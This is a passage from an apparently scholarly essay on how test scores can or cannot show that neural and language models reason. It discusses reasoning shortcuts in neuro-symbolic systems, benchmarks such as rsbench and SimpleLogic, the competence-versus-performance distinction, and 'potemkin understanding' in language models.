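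L(p) = max L and p(C | X) ≠ p\*(G | X)

L measures how well the system predicts the training answers, so the first condition means that no version of the system would predict them better. The second means that the symbols C the system assigns to an input X differ from the true ones, G. More training on the same data can't correct the symbols, since L is already at its maximum.

Addition of handwritten digits gives a simple example. The system has one network that reads each digit and a fixed rule that adds the two readings. Suppose the training set contains only two kinds of example, a 3 with a 4 (answer 7) and a 4 with a 5 (answer 9). The network could learn to read 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6:

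| Digits in the images | Correct sum | System's readings | System's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (in training) | 7 | 4 + 3 | 7 |
| 4 and 5 (in training) | 9 | 3 + 6 | 9 |
| 3 and 5 (new) | 8 | 4 + 6 | 10 ✗ |
| 3 and 3 (new) | 6 | 4 + 4 | 8 ✗ |

If the network reads 3 as a digit t, it must read 4 as 7 − t and 5 as 2 + t to get both training sums right. Any t from 0 to 7 gives a perfect training score. Only t = 3 is the intended reading, and the other seven are shortcuts. Thousands more images of the same two pairs would not rule out any of the shortcuts, but a single example of 3 with 3 would rule out all seven, because t + t = 6 only if t is 3.

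Marconato and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment with 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Three systems had F1 scores between 85.1 and 99.3 for the sums, but no higher than 0.3 for the digits. They misread nearly every digit in ways that still gave mostly correct sums.

A wider range of examples doesn't always help. In another task, the answer depends on whether the number of ones among three bits is odd, so a system that flips the first two bits still always gets the right answer. All the successful runs had learned a reasoning shortcut, even though the training set included every combination. Forcing the systems to treat each bit separately solved the problem here, but the experiment with 16 pairs had already used the same measure, and it didn't help there.

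Training on a second task with the same symbols was more reliable. Suppose the system in the example above also has to give the products, 12 for 3 and 4 and 20 for 4 and 5. The swapped readings give the right first product, since 4 × 3 is 12, but the wrong second one, since 3 × 6 is 18. In a small experiment of this kind, Marconato and colleagues trained their three systems on sums and products together, and all three scored above 98 for the digits. Labeling some of the digits directly also helped, though mostly in combination with other measures.

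### Measuring what the symbols mean

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, turned these ideas into a set of tests called rsbench, with tasks about arithmetic, logic and driving. It scores a system's answers and its symbols separately. It also measures collapse, the extent to which a system merges different symbols into one:

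collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of symbols the system should use and p is the number it does use. Collapse can be zero even when the system uses a reasoning shortcut. For example, a system that swaps 3 and 4 still uses both symbols, so the mistake shows up only in the score for the symbols.

Another program in rsbench counts a task's possible shortcuts before anyone trains a system on it. For the task with three bits, it found 24 when the training set contained every combination and 192 when it contained a single example.

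The driving task shows why wrong symbols matter even when the answers are right. A rule tells the car to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the network identifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops when it should. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested five systems on computer-generated traffic scenes, first with the original rules and then with the ambulance rules. The first two systems in the table apply explicit rules. The third learns from a few hundred images with labeled objects, and the last uses CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and text. All scores are F1.

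| System | Actions, original rules | Objects | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Network with some labeled objects | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The systems with explicit rules lost 18 and 10 points under the ambulance rules. They did better there than the ordinary network, but the network using CLIP, which has no explicit rules, did best. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a network without explicit rules has no obvious place to put new ones, and the researchers had to estimate which objects the last two networks had recognized. Still, having a symbolic part doesn't by itself show that a system will generalize, because the rules carry over to a new task only if the symbols mean the right things.

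A language model in a translate-then-solve system is less likely to swap its symbols, because it learned what "major" and "river" mean from ordinary text rather than from the answers to one task. But it can still mistranslate, and Sun and Meel's experiment suggests that rewarding only its answers does not rule out bad translations. Testers can adapt the remedy of adding a second task by asking another question about the same formulas. If the model dropped both negations from the ferry problem, the solver will still prove that River Elsuir is closed to ferries. But if the tester also asks whether River Elsuir is major, the solver will prove that it is, which shows that the translation was wrong.

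## From a test score to the claim that a system reasons

A tester can read the formulas of a translate-then-solve system to find out how it reached an answer. Ordinary language models produce no such formulas, so the claim that they reason usually rests on an argument from test scores:

1. The system answers the test's questions correctly.
2. No shortcut available to the system would produce those answers.
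3. Therefore, the system reasons.

The tester also has to rule out luck and memorized answers, but asking many new questions mostly does this. Shortcuts are harder to rule out because the premise covers all of them, including those nobody has thought of.

People also argue in the other direction:

1. The system answers some questions incorrectly.
2. A system that reasons would have answered them correctly.
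3. Therefore, the system does not reason.

This argument fails if something other than poor reasoning caused the errors. For example, the symbolic system PWL lost points because it used a different logic from the one used for the answer key, and because its grammar didn't cover some sentences.

### Two meanings of "reasons"

Both arguments depend on what it means to reason. Under a behavioral definition, a system reasons about a type of problem if it keeps answering correctly when names, numbers and wording change, and changes its answer when the logic requires it.

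Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes a way to measure part of this. The model should satisfy

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here x is a problem, t(x) is the same problem after a change that preserves its logic, and κ gives the model's probabilities for what comes next. V is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and ε is the largest V allowed. Suppose a model gives River Elsuir a probability of 90% and River Giffeleney 10%. If reordering the passage, which should make no difference, changes these to 60% and 40%, then V is (0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.3.

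A model that names River Wulstershire whatever the passage contains would have a perfect V of 0, so V alone isn't enough. Højer's second measure is how close the model comes to giving a probability of 1 to conclusions that follow by a particular rule.

Under the other definition, a system reasons only if it reaches its answers by working through the inference. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defends a similar view of intelligence. Block argues that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. Block's best-known example is a machine with a stored reply to anything a person might type.

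*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the claim that no memorizing machine could pass for a person in conversation.

One obstacle for such a machine is its size. If the three river lengths and the threshold can each be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, the Wulstershire passage alone has 1,000⁴, or a trillion, versions. Stored answers are therefore unlikely to explain a high score on freshly generated questions. A shortcut needs far less space, since "pick the shortest river" gives an answer to every version.

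The two definitions lead to different conclusions about how some real models do arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four models, including Llama 3 8B, as they solved problems such as 226 − 68. The researchers found no procedure like the column-by-column subtraction a child might use, and no table of memorized answers. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance, and the researchers could match 91% of these neurons with simple patterns. One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range.

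Together, such rules can pick out a single number. Suppose a second neuron favors numbers that end in 8 and a third favors numbers below 165. Only 158, the right answer, fits all three rules.

A model that gets these problems right for numbers up to 1,000, the range in the study, meets the behavioral definition of reasoning about subtraction within that range. It probably doesn't meet the process definition, because it never works through a subtraction. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a method just because people don't use it. They judge a method by how general it is instead. A collection of overlapping rules is more general than a list of answers but less general than a procedure for subtraction. Knowing the process still helps to predict behavior that nobody has tested. For example,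 a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help the model with results in the millions.

Even people who judge reasoning by the process behind an answer disagree about which processes count. Højer argues that language models don't reason, because they only assign probabilities to the next word based on the text so far, and nothing in their training enforces logic. But the first part of this description also fits a theorem prover running on a computer with finite memory. Its next state depends only on its current one, and its proofs are still valid.

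Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* that a model that imitates a person thinking out loud, tests the results and revises them is already doing a form of reasoning. They consider this reasoning brittle because the model lacks common sense and experience of the world.

A test score is direct evidence only of how a system behaves. It supports a claim about how the system reached its answers only if the tester has ruled out the other processes that would give the same answers. Researchers can sometimes look inside a model instead, as Yoon and colleagues did for negation, but outsiders can do this only with open models.

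### Near-perfect scores that did not carry over

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested the no-shortcut premise on problems so simple that the premise should have held. Each problem in their set, SimpleLogic, gives facts about a person called Alice, such as "Alice is smart", rules such as "If smart, evil", and a statement to check, such as "Alice is evil". The answer is "true" if the statement follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. Proofs take at most six steps. The problems require no outside knowledge, because the adjectives come from a fixed list of 150, their ordinary meanings don't matter, and the sentences all follow the same template.

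The researchers trained BERT on these problems. They first proved that it could do the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. Any failure after training would therefore mean that BERT had not learned the method, even though the network could carry it out.

They generated training problems in two ways:

- **Rules first:** choose facts and rules at random, then work out which statements follow.
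- **Answers first:** decide at random which statements will be true, then choose facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

Both methods can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they produce some more often than others. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on new problems, by the number of steps required.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
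| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A system that had learned the rules of inference would do equally well in all four rows. Training BERT on both kinds of problem didn't achieve this. It scored at least 95.6% at every depth on new problems from the mixture, but only 55.2% on six-step problems generated by a slightly altered version of the answers-first method.

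Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to statistical cues, such as the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true". This was the answer to 92.7% of the rules-first problems with 80 rules. A system can therefore do better than guessing by counting rules. The cue follows from how logic works, not from careless question writing.

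To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, the researchers removed problems until about half of those with each rule count, up to 80, had the answer "true". After training on this balanced set, BERT's accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Relying on the rule count evidently caused some of BERT's errors, but not all of them.

Removing several cues together quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", the number of problems to generate for each one kept is

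k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

Suppose p is 97.5%, so only 2.5% of the generated problems have the answer "false". To get 100 balanced problems, the tester needs 50 "false" ones and has to generate 2,000 problems, so k is 20. In the rules-first data, k was about 5 for problems with exactly 15 facts. It rose to 20 when the rules also had a particular average length, and to 56 when there were also exactly 58 rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing every cue is infeasible.

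They also conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, which is a little too sweeping. After training on rules-first problems, it scored above 99% on proofs of up to two steps from either source, but it did much worse on long proofs.

Better training problems can greatly improve a model's performance. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) used a narrower task in which each rule has only one condition, so finding a proof is like finding a route through a network of points. The researchers designed the training problems to make simple cues useless and to include long searches as often as short ones. After training on these problems, a small six-layer model was nearly perfect, even on kinds of network it had not trained on.

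They also identified the method the model uses internally. For each point, the model records which other points can be reached from it, and each layer combines these records. If point 1 leads to point 3 and point 3 leads to point 5, the next layer records that point 1 leads to point 5. This method satisfies the process definition about as well as any method could.

A version trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage 13 or 14 but no more. Searching larger networks was harder to learn, and adding parameters to the model didn't help. The researchers suggest that other training methods may be necessary, and Huang and colleagues' gradual schedule seems to be one such method.

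*Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) tries another remedy, adding the steps of each proof to the SimpleLogic problems so that a model learns to choose the next rule to apply instead of guessing the final answer. Counting the rules helps little with that choice.

### Cues that people leave in the data

Questions written by people contain cues from their writers' habits. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a strict standard for a test of language understanding with two possible answers:

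p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

No single feature, such as the presence of a particular word, should make either answer more likely. For example, in a test of whether film reviews are positive, half the reviews containing "amazing" should be negative, because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

Small habits are enough to violate this standard. Suppose people collecting reviews reject a share r of the negative ones that contain "amazing" because they sound odd. The share of the remaining "amazing" reviews that are positive is

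1 / (2 − r)

If r is 10%, this is 52.6%. In a sample of 100 such reviews, that imbalance would be indistinguishable from chance. With 10,000 reviews, anything above about 51.2% is statistically significant at the 1% level, so the imbalance is detectable and a model can learn it. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the cue more reliable.

The standard is too strict for many practical purposes. The word "amazing" is evidence that a reviewer liked a film, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting reviews should use it. But they argue that a high score obtained this way doesn't show that the system understands how people express opinions.

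### How much ten right answers prove

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to one question in three. If ten questions are unrelated, the chance that it gets all of them right is

(1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049 ≈ 0.0017%

A perfect score would then be excellent evidence that the system didn't use this shortcut. But if the answer to all ten questions is the shortest river, a system that always picks the shortest river will get them all right, along with any number of further questions of the same kind.

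What matters is how many independent chances the shortcut has to fail. Suppose a tester writes ten questions from m templates. The shortcut works on a third of all templates, and for any one template it works on every question or on none. The chance of a perfect score is then (1/3)ᵐ:

| Templates | Questions per template | Chance that the shortcut gets all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.0017% |
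| 5 | 2 | 0.41% |
| 2 | 5 | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | 33% |

The SimpleLogic experiment had a version of this problem. The rules-first method could generate any number of test problems, but most of them would contain the same cues as the training problems. The answers-first problems tested BERT's shortcuts in a new way, and the shortcuts failed. The Birds-Electricity test has the same weakness, because most of its questions share twelve rules.

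After a hundred questions of one kind, a tester will usually learn more from a few that break the pattern than from another hundred of the same kind. Even then, the calculation needs a success rate for the shortcut, so testers can use it to rule out only shortcuts that someone has specified.

### When a wrong answer proves little

The distinction between competence and performance, which psychologists have used for decades, complicates the argument from failure. Competence is what someone knows or is able to do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines should also make this distinction.

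Babies seem to know that objects fall, even though they drop their favorite toys. When researchers show them puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface. They seem to drop their toys for some reason other than ignorance, such as poor motor control.

Sometimes the failure remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This makes it much more plausible that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

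Millière and Rathkopf describe three things that can hide a language model's abilities:

- **Extra demands of the task.** A model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, yet give a higher probability to the grammatical one. The question requires it to comment on grammar as well as to follow it.
- **Too little computation.** A model may fail when it has to answer immediately and succeed when it can write out its steps, much as a student may need pen and paper.
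- **Interference.** A small network trained on arithmetic can learn a general method and still make mistakes for a while, because answers it memorized earlier get in the way.

Unequal test conditions can also distort comparisons between people and language models. One study found that people did better than models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got no examples. When another researcher gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

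Zero-shot tests like FictionalGeoQA give a system no examples from the dataset, which makes it harder for the system to learn the dataset's shortcuts. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of reasoning, but a low score is harder to interpret, because the system may not have understood what kind of answer was required.

The distinction is easy to abuse, because a model's defenders can blame any failure on performance. For example, language models had done as well as people on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but they did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to use analogies. Defenders replied that a scrambled alphabet requires careful counting, which the models were bad at.

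Both explanations fit the lower scores. To choose between them, a tester has to remove the suspected obstacle, for example by giving the model a tool for counting, and check whether the failure disappears. Nim's teachers did the equivalent when they replaced speech with signs. If the model still fails, the obstacle becomes a much less plausible explanation.

A system might fail the river question because it has trouble comparing numbers. As with the redefined "lake", a tester can check this by asking a matching question, such as "Which of these rivers are shorter than 400 kilometers?" *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a single test cannot prove that a system has an ability or that it lacks one.

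### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Some failures look harder to excuse. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When completing a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, but when asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to question whether exams designed for people can test models. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

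An exam for people can be short because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that rules out every human misunderstanding. If models misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, they can answer every keystone question correctly without understanding the concept.

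This is a version of the no-shortcut premise. Exam writers know a good deal about how students go wrong, but much less about how models do. The paper shows formally that keystones are valid for models if models and people have the same possible misunderstandings. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that every misunderstanding a model might have is one a person might also have.

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model made mistakes when using a concept it had defined correctly, which they call the potemkin rate.

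| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing on yes-or-no questions, which is wrong half the time, gives a rate of 1. When writing examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went wrong 23% of the time, compared with 62% for Qwen2-VL.

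*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human scores for comparison. Both objections are fair. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that the tasks were too hard only with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They have a better answer to the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test of understanding. They also required models to classify several examples correctly, and found that this made the models' later answers only modestly more reliable.

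The paper doubled only the error rates for yes-or-no questions. The post halves all the error rates, on the further grounds that doubling makes them look worse. It therefore gives an error rate of 20% for the writing and editing tasks, although the models got 40% of them wrong.

A deeper problem is that the paper's definition doesn't allow for slips. It treats a concept as a rule that sorts every case into right and wrong, so a model that gets even one case wrong has the wrong rule. By that standard, a native English speaker who once said "I swimmed yesterday" would not understand the past tense. GPT-4o recognized that its own words didn't rhyme, which suggests that it knew what the scheme required but failed to produce it. That would be closer to a performance error than to a facade of understanding. Still, an error rate of 40% is far too high to explain as occasional slips.

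Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write examples and then, in a separate conversation, to judge them. On an inconsistency scale where 0 means full agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.04. R1's judgments therefore conflicted with its own examples only about 2% of the time, but its answers differed from the answer key on about 24% of the yes-or-no questions. R1 may have had a stable but mistaken idea of some concepts. Some answers in the key are also debatable, because part of the test involves judging whether posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" show particular psychological biases.

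A second, automated measure gave a higher potemkin rate of 0.62. Each model wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded its own answers, and also graded answers that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. The researchers call the result a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. But the measure also counts failures to write a deliberately wrong answer or to grade one, and a model can fail at either without misunderstanding the concept. OpenAI's o3-mini had a rate of 0.66 on this measure and an inconsistency score of only 0.03 on the other, so the two are very unlikely to measure the same thing.

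These rates do not describe the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, for example, followed nearly all the redefinitions that Wu and Xiao stated in its prompts. This task was easier in one respect, because the model could consult the definition, but the result shows that current models can do more with a definition than repeat it.

### The reply that people use shortcuts too

People also take shortcuts, and they often fail logic tests that they are capable of passing. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers dismiss people's mistakes as slips but treat models' mistakes as evidence that the models lack the ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do.

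Using a shortcut now and then doesn't prove that a system can't reason, because people who can reason also skim questions sometimes. A fair test gives people the same items under the same conditions and counts their mistakes too. Jia and Liang did something close to this when they compared people's errors with those of four systems, and the comparison strengthened their evidence of word matching.

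The reply doesn't support the argument from success. A person who answers the river question by picking the smallest number hasn't applied the rule either, and a teacher would ask another question to find out whether they could. It is usually more accurate to say that a system reached certain answers by reasoning, or reasons reliably about certain kinds of problem, than to say that it does or doesn't reason.

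Equal scores can also hide different weaknesses. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared people with reasoning models on a task that required gathering clues and then making a choice. The two groups were about equally successful overall. People were nearly optimal at gathering clues and lost accuracy mainly when drawing a conclusion from them, while the models had the opposite pattern. A test that supplied all the clues would have missed the models' main weakness. FictionalGeoQA is such a test, because it puts every necessary fact in the passage.
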